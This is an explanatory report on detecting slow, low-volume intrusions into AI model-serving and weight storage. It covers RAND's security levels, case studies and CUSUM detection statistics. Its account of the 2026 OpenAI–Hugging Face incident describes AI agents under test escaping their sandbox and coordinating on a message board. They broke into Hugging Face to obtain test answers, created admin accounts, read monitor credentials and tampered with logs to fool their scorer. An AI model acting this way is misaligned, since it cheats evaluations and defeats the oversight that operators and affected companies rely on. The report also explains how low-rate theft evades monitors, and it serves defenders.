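# Detecting slow, low-volume intrusions into AI model-serving systems and model-weight storage

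## How a model is served, where its weights sit, and what counts as a slow intrusion

A large language model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which the developer produces through training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Companies that sell access to a model keep its weights in data centres on inference servers, which hold the weights in memory and answer users' requests. Intrusion detection for these systems means using the machines' records to work out whether someone has got in without authorisation.

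Detecting an intrusion is harder when the intruder is patient. An alarm that fires when one account downloads too much in an hour will catch a thief in a hurry, but it will probably miss one who takes a little every day or spreads the downloads over hundreds of accounts.

The financial motive for stealing a model's weights is to avoid the cost of training. In its report on securing model weights, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model, once somebody has it, cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A thief also escapes whatever monitoring and restrictions the developer had placed around the model.

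### From the user's account to the inference server and back

A question typed into a chatbot leaves the user's device with a credential attached, either a login session or an API key, a long secret string that identifies a customer's software. The request reaches a gateway, or API server, which stands between the public internet and the model. An identity service checks that the credential is valid. The identity log records the account, the time, the network address and the method of authentication. The gateway log records the account, the model requested, the number of tokens in and out and, if the company keeps it, the text.

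The gateway passes the request to an inference server, which uses the model's weights to compute a probability for every possible next token, samples one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Ordinary system logs contain almost nothing about this computation. They record processes (which program started, under which account, and which program launched it) and network flows (which addresses exchanged traffic, for how long, and how many bytes went each way). Flow logs don't include the content of the traffic, so a gigabyte of stolen weights looks the same in them as a gigabyte of ordinary text.

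The answer then goes back through the gateway to the user. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) builds a defence on this arrangement. It assumes that the API server is the only way out of the inference server, and that a tamper-evident log holds every input and output together with the random seed, the number that fixes the "random" draws. A company has to engineer that single exit, because administrators, monitoring tools and software updates all need connections to the same machines, and each connection is another possible way out.

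### From training storage to GPU memory

Training software writes the weights to bulk storage as a set of files. A model registry, or catalogue of versions, records the new version's name, location and usually a checksum (a short value that changes if the file changes). When an inference server starts, the deployment software looks up the approved version, fetches the encrypted files and requests the decryption key from a key service. It does this using a service identity, which is an account for software rather than a person. The server decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of its GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic.

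Every step is logged. The registry log records who added, approved or changed a version. The storage access log records which identity read which file and when, and the key service's log records which identity used which key. Even RAND's lowest security level requires a record of which account accessed the weights and when, and the next level adds a key management system.

A complete read of the weights is not suspicious in itself, because servers load the whole file every time they start, which may happen many times a day in a large fleet. An intruder who takes over a running inference server has the decrypted weights in memory and doesn't need to request a file or a key, so the storage and key logs won't show the intrusion. Defenders then have to look for it in the process log, the network flows and the served answers. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data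 while a program is using it, would reduce this exposure. The experts RAND interviewed agreed overwhelmingly that it was the right next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production.

Copies of the weights may also sit outside the central store, because researchers fine-tune and inspect models and this is easier with the weights nearby. The central store's log doesn't record access to these copies. RAND's second security level bans weights from laptops and requires the company either to block non-compliant copies or to search its own network for them regularly. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that weights were still sometimes kept on researchers' own machines, though she expected companies to scale this back.

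### Four aims that leave different traces

"The model was hacked" can mean at least four different things, and a detector built for one may be useless for the others.

An intruder who wants to copy the weights has to move a large amount of data out of the facility. The traces are a storage read by an identity that shouldn't be accessing the weights, a key request when no server is starting up, or outbound traffic that doesn't match user demand. An intruder who controls an inference server could instead hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary answers, a technique known as steganography. This leaves slight anomalies in the text, which Rinberg and colleagues look for by re-running served requests on a trusted machine.

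An intruder may instead use stolen credentials to get answers or GPU time at someone else's expense. They don't move large amounts of data out or touch the weight files. The identity log may show a familiar key used from an unfamiliar address or at an unusual hour. The gateway log may show a customer sending questions that differ from their usual ones, and if the intruder runs their own programs, the process log will record them. This aim most resembles legitimate use, since the system is doing what it does for everyone else.

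An intruder who alters the model sends a small amount of data in rather than taking data out. Defenders can look for this in writes to storage, registry entries whose checksum has changed, and server code that no longer matches the approved version. RAND covers alteration only briefly because its report is about theft, but it recommends keeping a "gold image", a read-only reference copy of security-relevant software, and comparing the running software against it. Thiergart gives sabotage more weight, arguing that rivals with similar capabilities will have growing reasons to damage each other's models, and that covert damage with a gradual effect is very hard to detect.

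An attacker can copy a model's behaviour through queries, without breaking in. In a distillation campaign, the attacker sends the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The weights never move, so the storage, key and process logs contain no trace of it. The evidence is in the gateway log and in whatever the company knows about who opened the accounts. RAND lists distillation among its attack methods, along with model extraction, which tries to recover the weights themselves from a model's answers. Most of its experts agreed that nobody really knew how feasible such AI-specific attacks were.

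An intruder may also combine these aims. Stolen credentials are often a step toward a larger goal, so an alert about unusual use of a key may be the earliest sign of an attempt to access the weights.

### A terabyte and a password

RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more, and it considers this an advantage for the defender, as do Rinberg and colleagues. Moving a terabyte takes either a conspicuous burst of traffic or a long time, and both give the defender a chance to detect the theft. Rinberg and colleagues add that a model server's work is predictable (matrix multiplication and text), which also helps the defender, but that users expect to make an enormous number of calls every day, which is a large disadvantage. A thief may not need to move the whole file, since a copy at reduced numerical precision still performs decently. RAND advises planning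 for a theft of a tenth of the nominal size or less, though even a tenth of a terabyte is a lot of data to move unnoticed.

Measuring how much data leaves a system can't detect the theft of a password or encryption key, because both are too small. A strong encryption key is 32 bytes long, so a terabyte would hold about thirty billion of them. An intruder can send a key or password out in a single network packet, or memorize it.

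So a defender can detect the theft of weights when they are moved, but access to them looks normal because servers read them all the time. The movement of a password is invisible, so the defender has to detect its theft earlier, when somebody reads it, or later, when somebody uses it from the wrong place.

Research secrets are even harder to protect. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that techniques for building models lack the "size defense" that weights have. Participants in their workshop thought that some of the most valuable techniques could leak through an overheard phone call. A company can revoke a stolen password and watch for attempts to use it, but it can't revoke a stolen technique and has no logs from the data centre where the thief uses it.

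### What makes an intrusion low-rate

A low-rate intrusion keeps its activity in any one period or account below the level that triggers an alarm. Whether an intrusion meets this definition depends on how activity is counted, since a campaign that is invisible under one method can be obvious under another. There are at least four methods of counting under which a campaign may go undetected.

A thief who copies out a terabyte evenly over a year sends about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or 114 megabytes an hour. If the provider sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, as in a worked example by Rinberg and colleagues, the theft adds less than 0.3 percent to the total. Ordinary differences in traffic between weekdays and weekends will be much larger than that.

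An intrusion's volume can be low per account, per host or per log source. It is low per account when, for example, a thousand accounts each behave like one enthusiastic customer. For hosts, Rinberg and colleagues imagine 10,000 compromised servers that each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, which for a terabyte model is 100 megabytes per server. It is low per log source when, for example, a service identity logs in at an unusual time, a key request comes without a server start, an unfamiliar program runs and a connection goes to a new address. Each log then holds one oddity too mild to justify alerting someone urgently, although the whole sequence, which no single log contains, is suspicious.

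RAND's third security level already includes some of this regrouping. Defenders at that level should add up anomalies across all of a user's sessions, in case each session is small, and across all users in a given period, in case many fictitious accounts become active at the same time.

Low-rate does not have to mean slow. The 10,000 servers could finish in minutes. Rinberg and colleagues therefore treat speed as a separate question and distinguish three settings for weight theft:

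- Fast theft is over before people can intervene. The 10,000 leaking servers are their example.
- Intermediate theft takes days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team time to detect it and perhaps stop it.
- Slow theft takes months or years, by which time the stolen model may no longer be worth having.

One argument is that an attacker facing any working detector must either move quickly and risk getting caught or stay below the detectable rate and take longer. If the theft takes long enough, it hardly matters to either the attacker or the defender.

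This argument seems right about a model's economic value, at least while new models keep displacing old ones. It is less reassuring about misuse, because a model that could help somebody build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out. The argument also assumes that the thief needs most of the file before any of it is useful. An attacker who uses stolen credentials or distills the model gets some value from every answer as soon as it arrives, and so loses much less by going slowly.

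### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the shared vocabulary in this field comes from RAND's 2024 report. It lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. Experts from AI companies, government and the security industry helped rate how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker. The report's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond to those classes, and a system at a given level can probably hold off the matching class of attacker. Higher levels require more monitoring.

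| Level | Attacker it should hold off | Logging and monitoring it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A record of which account accessed the weights, and when |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All sensitive actions in a log that nobody can edit afterwards; checks on copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Automated anomaly detection, plus people reading samples of the traffic |
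| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Logs protected by hardware; an alert on any communication outside a small set of known patterns |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Chiefly isolation: outside production use, weights sit on a network with no link to the outside |

The levels rest on expert judgement, not measured break-in rates. The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND said that SL5 was not achievable at the time. It also stated that most advanced, persistent intruders go undiscovered for years, which would make slow intrusions the normal case. This claim is plausible, but the study RAND cites for it is about how long software flaws stay secret and doesn't measure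 how long intruders go undiscovered.

Others have since built on the scheme. Rinberg and colleagues present their method as a way to get from SL3 to SL4 and as groundwork for SL5. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people that wants American laboratories to have the option of SL5 within three years of her May 2025 talk. She guessed informally then that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with some well below that, but this estimate is now well over a year old. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel set of five levels for research secrets, with 44 attack vectors. Their levels put far more emphasis on people and on dividing knowledge so that no single employee has all of it.

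### False alarms, missed detections and baselines

Any detector will sometimes fire on harmless activity (a false alarm) and sometimes fail to fire during a real intrusion (a missed detection). A simple threshold alarm fires when one measurement passes a fixed level, so reducing one kind of mistake increases the other. Lowering the threshold catches smaller thefts but also flags many more customers who are merely busy. To reduce both kinds of mistake, the defender needs better evidence, such as another log or data from a longer stretch of time.

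A false-alarm rate means little unless we know what it is a rate of. If a system serves ten million requests a day, a detector that wrongly flags one in ten thousand harmless requests will produce about a thousand false alarms a day, and a security team that spends its week dismissing them will eventually dismiss a real alarm. False alarms can be measured per event, per day, or as the chance of at least one in a year, and two detectors are comparable only if both use the same measure.

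Missed intrusions are harder to count because nobody noticed them. Researchers usually estimate them by staging attacks and seeing how many the detector finds, so the estimate depends on how closely the staged attacks resemble real ones. For slow intrusions, the detection delay (the time from the start of the intrusion to the first alarm it causes) is often more useful to the defender than just knowing whether the intrusion was detected. An alarm after three days may come early enough to protect the weights, but after eleven months it may only help establish when they were stolen.

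A detector identifies unusual activity by comparing it with a baseline, a record of normal behaviour. For a model service, this record goes out of date quickly. A new model release, a big new customer or a change in how servers share work can shift every number in a day, so companies keep updating the baseline. These updates help a patient intruder. If the theft was already under way when the company recorded its baseline, the detector treats it as normal. If the theft grows slowly enough, each update absorbs a little more of it. Under RAND's SL4, staff examine every unfamiliar pattern and either treat it as a breach or add it to the list of legitimate uses. This is stricter than automatic updating, but if someone mistakenly approves the intruder's traffic, the detector will not flag it again.

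## Recorded intrusions: what gave them away and what was missed

Few intrusions into AI companies or their cloud providers have been described publicly in enough detail to show which log held the evidence and when someone read it. Five from 2022 to 2026 have been, though two of them are the two ends of one incident. None led to the confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The intruders were after test answers, emails, design documents and computing power, so the cases are mostly useful as analogies for weight theft.

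### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers and companies share models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside part of its production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder uploaded a malicious dataset, and a dataset-processing server ran the code hidden in it. The intruder then used credentials on that server to get into several internal clusters (groups of servers managed as one).

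The intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym. Such agents are language models with tools that act over many steps without a person directing each one. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat, in which the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and went to get them.

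The company followed up on 27 July with a detailed timeline, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze, puts the first action at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last four and a half days later, at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access. *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, Hugging Face's animated replay of the same record, counts 17,613 actions, an average of about 160 an hour. The pace was very uneven, with 1,135 actions on 10 July, when the agents were mostly looking around, and 7,677 the next day, or about five a minute.

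This intrusion was fast, even faster than those totals suggest, because the agents did not get into Hugging Face's production servers until about two days after the first recorded action. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report lists the first data leaving a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. The agents ran their first command on such a server that afternoon, and in under 13 hours they had administrative access across several clusters. Hugging Face's own alarms therefore had about 58 hours to detect the intrusion, most of them on a Saturday and Sunday.

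The activity was scattered, however. The agents worked from many temporary, isolated computers, called sandboxes, and ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. They passed their instructions through public websites with good reputations, so a list of suspicious addresses would have helped little. They also took small amounts of data. One private file was 731 megabytes, less than a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model, and another was 16 megabytes. Much of this activity was low-rate when counted per host or per log source, even though it was fast overall. The 10,000 leaking servers in Rinberg and colleagues' hypothetical case follow the same pattern.

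Hugging Face wrote in its disclosure that it caught the compromise by correlating signals from its detection system, which uses a language model to separate security signals from daily noise. According to noze's summary of the later timeline, several layers of the security system raised signals during the attack, but nobody connected them in time and the alerts were not treated as urgently as they should have been. Both accounts can be true if the correlation worked, but late. One of the company's repairs also suggests a delay, since a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

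The log was also hard to read because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. A plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators had to reproduce the encoding to find the rest. They used language models to work through more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first refused because the providers' safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

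Conventional flow logs did not help detect the intrusion, but they did help the company assess how much was lost. The company used them to rule out bulk extraction from an internal database that the agents had read.

### OpenAI's side of the same incident

The trouble at OpenAI started long before July. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but they could use Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. According to OpenAI's event list, an agent wrote an arbitrary file there on 20 April 2026. On 12 May an agent left a note in the store asking other agents for a missing file, and the notes grew into an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents were reaching the internet through the store.

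Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points to see which ones respond. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible reason is that hacking is expected during a hacking test, so the baseline for that part of the network already included behaviour that would have been alarming elsewhere.

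Late on 4 July the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline. While restoring it, responders found an unauthorised user account and other signs that someone had administrator-level control. They took the store down, revoked credentials and closed the security holes they knew of. Responders had found the message board eight days earlier, but the people in charge of incident response still did not know that it existed or why it mattered. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the early hours of 8 July agents were back on the internet.

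The next alarm came on 19 July, six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. It concerned unusual identity-related calls inside OpenAI's systems, and at first nobody connected it with Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The link emerged on 20 July, when the two companies compared evidence. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. It added that its own investigation had turned up the same account and the name of OpenAI's package store.

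The length of the detection delay depends on what counts as detection. The first alarm came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but nobody understood what it meant until 20 July, ten weeks after the first note on the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. Failing to act seems to have been the larger problem, since employees had looked at the evidence in May, June and early July.

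The alarm on 19 July fired at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to the monitoring tool that had raised the alarm.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research investigated the agents' behavior. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work on OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. If the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered all came from those 700, they averaged about 25 per agent, though the two counts come from different records. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the same investigation, adds that agents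 tried to tamper with logs to fool the program that scored their answers. OpenAI says that none of the log tampering it observed reached the copies that its monitors read.

OpenAI also kept the reasoning that models of this kind write out before they act, but nobody was watching it for signs of an intrusion. The company's monitoring of such reasoning had concentrated on employees' use of coding agents and much less on research tests. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company built or extended this monitoring after learning what the attack looked like, and it gives no false-alarm rate. If the monitor had also paged the team for every harmless hacking test, its warning might have met the same response as the alarm of 27 June.

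### Storm-0558, 2023

The best-documented case of a rule detecting an intrusion without relying on volume comes from outside the AI industry. In May 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, which the US government links to China, began reading email held on Microsoft's cloud service. The victims included 22 organisations and more than 500 people, among them the US commerce secretary. The main account is the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

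The group had obtained a signing key, the secret that Microsoft's identity system uses to mark login tokens as genuine. The group used the key to make its own tokens, which the mail service accepted. There was no password guessing and no burst of failed logins to trigger a threshold alarm. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and should have retired it in 2021. Microsoft never established how the group got the key, and said that because of its retention policies it no longer had logs that could show the theft.

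The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the forged tokens, which Microsoft had missed. The department paid for a more expensive licence that included a log of every access to an item of mail. Its security team had written a rule, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, to check that log, and the rule fired in mid-June 2023. According to a joint advisory from the American cyber agency CISA and the FBI that July, the log entries were unusual because their application identifier did not normally access mail in that department. One such entry is enough to trigger this kind of rule, so it can catch a patient intruder who reads only a few emails.

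The rule had raised false alarms before, and the new alerts could have passed for normal activity. State Department analysts rated them as a moderate event but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Microsoft took about ten more days to confirm how the intruders were getting in, and then found the other victims. The earliest known access was on 15 May, so the group had been downloading large amounts of mail for about a month before it was detected. It took around 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

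It is hard to say how much longer the group could have continued, but customers on the cheaper licence didn't have the log, so they could not have written the same rule. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to provide more of its logs at no extra charge.

### Linwei Ding at Google, 2022–2023

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains AI models. According to the federal indictment of March 2024, he copied more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. That is one or two files a day on average, well within what an engineer might handle at work.

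The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They did not contain weights, but this case resembles slow weight theft by an insider more than the others do, in both pace and means. Ding's job gave him access to the material. He put the contents into new documents before uploading them, which according to the indictment helped him avoid immediate detection. His personal account was on Google's own cloud service, so the destination would not have looked unusual in a flow log.

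On 2 December 2023 he uploaded more files to a second personal account, and Google noticed for the first time. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He resigned on 26 December. Three days later Google learned that he had appeared at an investors' event in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. It then cut off his access, searched his network history and found a year of earlier uploads.

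The record of those uploads had existed all along, but Google searched it only after learning about Ding's activities outside the company, 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last of the series. Badge records also wrongly showed him in a Google building on days in December when he was in China, because a colleague had scanned his badge for him. A rule comparing badge scans with login locations might have caught the mismatch without counting any files.

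In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets.

### ShadowRay, 2023–2025

Ray is an open-source program that divides AI work, including training and inference, among many machines. One of its interfaces runs whatever code it receives and, as originally shipped, did not require a password. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, maintained that this was a design choice and that customers should keep Ray on a private network, but many did not. Oligo Security reported in *ShadowRay* (March 2024) that attackers had been taking over exposed Ray servers for about seven months.

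Oligo found hundreds of compromised clusters. The attackers' most visible activity was mining cryptocurrency, but the same machines held passwords for production databases, access keys for services such as OpenAI and Hugging Face, and in some cases models. Oligo dated the start of the attacks to September 2023, partly from signs that one of the attackers' servers was already accepting connections then. This date is less certain than those in the other cases because it relies more on evidence from the attackers' equipment than on victims' logs.

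The victims missed the attack for two reasons. Many vulnerability scanners did not report the open interface because Anyscale disputed that it was a flaw. Ray is also designed to run submitted code, so a malicious job looks much like any other job in its records. The better evidence was in the process log, which showed mining programs that don't belong on a training server, and in outbound connections to mining services. High load is a poor signal because AI training normally keeps a cluster busy all night.

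In November 2025 Oligo described a second wave, which it called ShadowRay 2.0, in which the malicious code spread from one Ray cluster to the next by itself. The attackers kept their miners well below full capacity so that the load would attract less attention. Oligo found signs that the campaign had been running since September 2024. It also counted over 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report, but nobody knows how many of them the attackers entered. Oligo sells software that watches for this kind of attack, so it has an interest in the problem looking large, though its basic finding doesn't depend on the larger numbers.

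### What the cases have in common

Outside information helped reveal or explain four of the five cases. Microsoft heard from a customer, Google learned of a speech the thief had given in Beijing, the owners of the Ray clusters got information from Oligo, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to understand what its agents had done. Only Hugging Face found its intruder unaided. Outside reports are an unreliable way to detect the theft of a weights file, because the thief can keep the copy on a private server, where no customer would notice it, and never mention it publicly.

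In most of the cases the evidence was already on disk, which matters for spending because companies naturally respond to a breach by collecting more logs. More logging would have helped Microsoft's customers on the cheaper licence, and keeping logs longer might have let Microsoft find out how it lost its key. But more logs would have done little for Google, which already had the upload history, or for OpenAI, which already had the agents' reasoning in writing. Those two companies needed a person or program to review old records before a scandal prompted it.

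Logs are also much less useful when many users share one credential. OpenAI had given its research agents a shared credential for the package store, so the credential alone could not show which agent was doing what. TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform* reports that after an earlier break-in, Hugging Face abolished organisation tokens (keys that belonged to a whole organisation), which the company said made access easier to trace and audit.

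The rules that worked best checked whether an action made sense at all. The State Department's rule checked whether an application normally reads mail, and OpenAI's alarm of 19 July concerned unusual use of identities. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An alarm on any new administrator account that no employee had requested could have fired on the first one. Noze similarly concludes that the damage at Hugging Face spread mainly through misused identities and permissions and only partly through flaws in code. Guarding access to the weights themselves is a separate problem, but one would start from checks like these.

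Volume did help detection when the amount of agent activity crashed OpenAI's package store on 4 July and led responders to investigate. A patient human intruder would have taken care not to crash anything, so the July incident was an easier test of the defences. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent had been mapping out what it could do and "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI found little evidence that its models had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scoring. An intruder with the same skills who tried to stay hidden from people would have left less to find.

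### The intrusions nobody noticed

This section leaves out intrusions that no one noticed and those that companies noticed but did not disclose. Some companies do keep intrusions private. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an intruder had read an internal OpenAI discussion forum early in 2023. OpenAI had told its staff in April 2023 but not the public.

Because of this selection effect, the cases cannot give a detection rate. We would expect to see five discovered intrusions whether defenders caught five out of six or five out of five hundred. The delays in the table probably understate how long the typical slow intruder lasts, because they leave out intrusions that have not been discovered, such as one that began in 2024 and is still running. The mix of ways intrusions were noticed may also be skewed, since a crashed server or a mining program is easier to notice than quiet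 copying. The cases can still show that a given log or rule was enough to catch a real intruder once, and where a company had the evidence and did not use it.

| Case | Way in | Duration | Rate of activity | Log that held the trace | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Malicious dataset run by a processing server | 4.5 days, of which about 58 hours in production systems | 17,613 actions; about five a minute on the busiest day | Security signals from several systems, useful only in combination | Its own team, with language-model triage | At most about 58 hours from the first production access |
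| OpenAI research systems, 2026 | Agents under test misused an internal package store | 20 April to 20 July | A few notes in May; heavy traffic by July | Package store records, identity calls, the agents' written reasoning | Its own staff and tools; Hugging Face helped establish the link | First alarm after about 10 weeks; full recognition after 13 |
| Storm-0558, 2023 | Forged login tokens made with a stolen signing key | At least six weeks | About 60,000 emails from the State Department alone | Log of access to individual mail items | The State Department, a customer | About a month |
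| Linwei Ding, 2022–2023 | An employee's normal access | Almost a year for the main series | One or two files a day on average | History of uploads from Google's network | Google, after news from outside | About 19 months |
| ShadowRay, 2023–2025 | Ray servers open to the internet without a password | About seven months before the first report; over a year for the later wave | Continuous mining, later held below full load | Process logs and outbound connections | Oligo Security, an outside firm | About seven months; over a year for the later wave |

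## Why volume thresholds miss slow activity and how cumulative tests catch it

Linwei Ding uploaded one or two files a day from Google's network for almost a year, a pace that an alarm on daily volume had little chance of detecting. An invented example with round numbers shows why, and how much more a defender can learn from the same data.

A server sends out an average of 100 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 5 GB, so about two days in three fall between 95 and 105 GB. The defender sets a threshold alarm at 115 GB, three standard deviations above the mean. An intruder then starts copying out a one-terabyte model at 2.5 GB a day, which will take 400 days.

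The calculations below assume that daily volumes are normally distributed and independent from day to day, and that the defender knows their true mean and standard deviation. In practice, none of these assumptions holds exactly.

### The threshold alarm

With no intruder, traffic exceeds the 115 GB threshold on 0.135 percent of days, or about once in 741 days. The intruder raises the mean to 102.5 GB, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the threshold, so the alarm fires about once in 161 days. The intruder takes around 400 GB in that time.

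The 161 days is an average, and individual waits vary widely. For this kind of alarm, the standard deviation of the wait is about as large as the average wait, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a manual for statistics software. In the example, the intruder has about an 8 percent chance of taking the whole terabyte without setting off the alarm.

When an alarm does fire, it comes on a day when legitimate traffic was already above 112 GB, so an analyst who looks into it will find a busy day and probably close the case. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much either. Setting it at about 111.6 GB would cut the average detection delay to 29 days, but it would also cause a false alarm every 98 days.

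The rule is weak because it discards almost everything the defender has recorded. It treats a day at 114 GB the same as a day at 90 GB, and it starts again every morning. If the defender instead adds the daily volumes together, the stolen volume grows in proportion to the number of days, while random variation grows only with the square root of that number. The theft is 2.5 GB against random variation of 5 GB after one day, and 250 GB against 50 GB after 100 days.

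### The CUSUM test

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a test that does this adding up day by day. Its usual name is CUSUM, for cumulative sum. Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, give the standard recursion, which in units of standard deviations is:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

Here S(t) is the score at the end of day t, and it starts at zero. z(t) is the day's volume in standard deviations above the mean, so 110 GB counts as 2 and 95 GB as −1. The defender subtracts a fixed allowance, k, every day, and the score never falls below zero. The alarm fires when the score exceeds a limit, h.

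With k = 0.25 and h = 8, four days at 103, 108, 99 and 106 GB have z values of 0.6, 1.6, −0.2 and 1.2, which move the score to 0.35, 1.70, 1.25 and 2.20. All four days are well below the old threshold, but the score is already more than a quarter of the way to the alarm level of 8. On a clean host z averages zero, so the allowance lowers the score by 0.25 a day and keeps it near the floor. The intruder raises the average z to 0.5, so the score tends to climb by 0.25 a day.

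The average time until a CUSUM alarm has no simple exact formula, but the statistician David Siegmund found a good approximation. Write d for the average daily drift of the score (−0.25 without the intruder, +0.25 with one) and b for h + 1.166. Then:

average days to alarm = (exp(−2db) + 2db − 1) / (2d²)

With b = 9.166, this gives about 738 days between false alarms and about 29 days to detect the intruder, who has by then taken about 72 GB. The threshold alarm had practically the same false-alarm rate but took more than five times as long to detect the theft.

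The approximation is accurate here. The software company SAS computed the same quantities numerically, and its table gives 736.78 and 28.76 days. Chen and colleagues compared Siegmund's formula with simulations and found differences of about 2 percent or less for shifts of up to one standard deviation, but larger differences for bigger shifts.

According to *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, the wait for a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so the risk is about the same every day. Even with an average of 738 days between false alarms, the chance of at least one in the first year is therefore about 39 percent.

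The detection delay also varies. When Chen and colleagues simulated a comparable case, with the test tuned to the shift that occurred, the standard deviation of the delay was a little under 60 percent of its mean. The same proportion here would give a standard deviation of about 17 days. The 29-day average assumes that the score is at zero when the theft begins. Knoth identifies this as the worst case in *xcusum.ad*, a manual page for a statistical program. Usually the score is already slightly above zero, and the average delay is a few days shorter.

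This variation matters if a smaller file is enough for the thief. RAND advised defenders to plan for the theft of a file a tenth of the model's nominal size, which would take 40 days to copy at 2.5 GB a day. The CUSUM test would usually raise an alarm before then, but perhaps one theft in five would finish first.

### How the delay grows as the leak shrinks

The table shows results for both detectors at other rates of theft from the same host, with the CUSUM settings unchanged. The CUSUM delay in the top row comes from Siegmund's formula, and the others come from SAS's table.

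| Stolen per day | Shift in standard deviations | Threshold: average delay and loss | CUSUM: average delay and loss | Time to move 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 GB | 0.1 | 536 days, 268 GB | 264 days, 132 GB | 2,000 days |
| 1.25 GB | 0.25 | 336 days, 420 GB | 84 days, 105 GB | 800 days |
| 2.5 GB | 0.5 | 161 days, 403 GB | 29 days, 72 GB | 400 days |
| 5 GB | 1 | 44 days, 220 GB | 11 days, 57 GB | 200 days |
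| 10 GB | 2 | 6 days, 63 GB | 5 days, 52 GB | 100 days |
| 15 GB | 3 | 2 days, 30 GB | 3.5 days, 52 GB | 67 days |

The threshold alarm is faster against the largest leak, so it makes sense to run it alongside CUSUM. As leaks get smaller, the CUSUM delay grows quickly, but the loss before detection grows much more slowly. If an intruder slows from 5 GB to 0.5 GB a day, the delay is 23 times as long, but the loss is only 2.3 times as large. The top row overstates detection performance, because many of the alarms at that rate would have occurred by chance anyway.

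The defender can tune the test by changing k and h. According to SigmaXL, k is usually set to half the shift that the defender most wants to catch. A test tuned to the 0.5 GB leak, with the same false-alarm rate as before, would detect that leak in about 207 days instead of 264. But it would take 39 days to detect the 2.5 GB leak, ten more than with the original settings.

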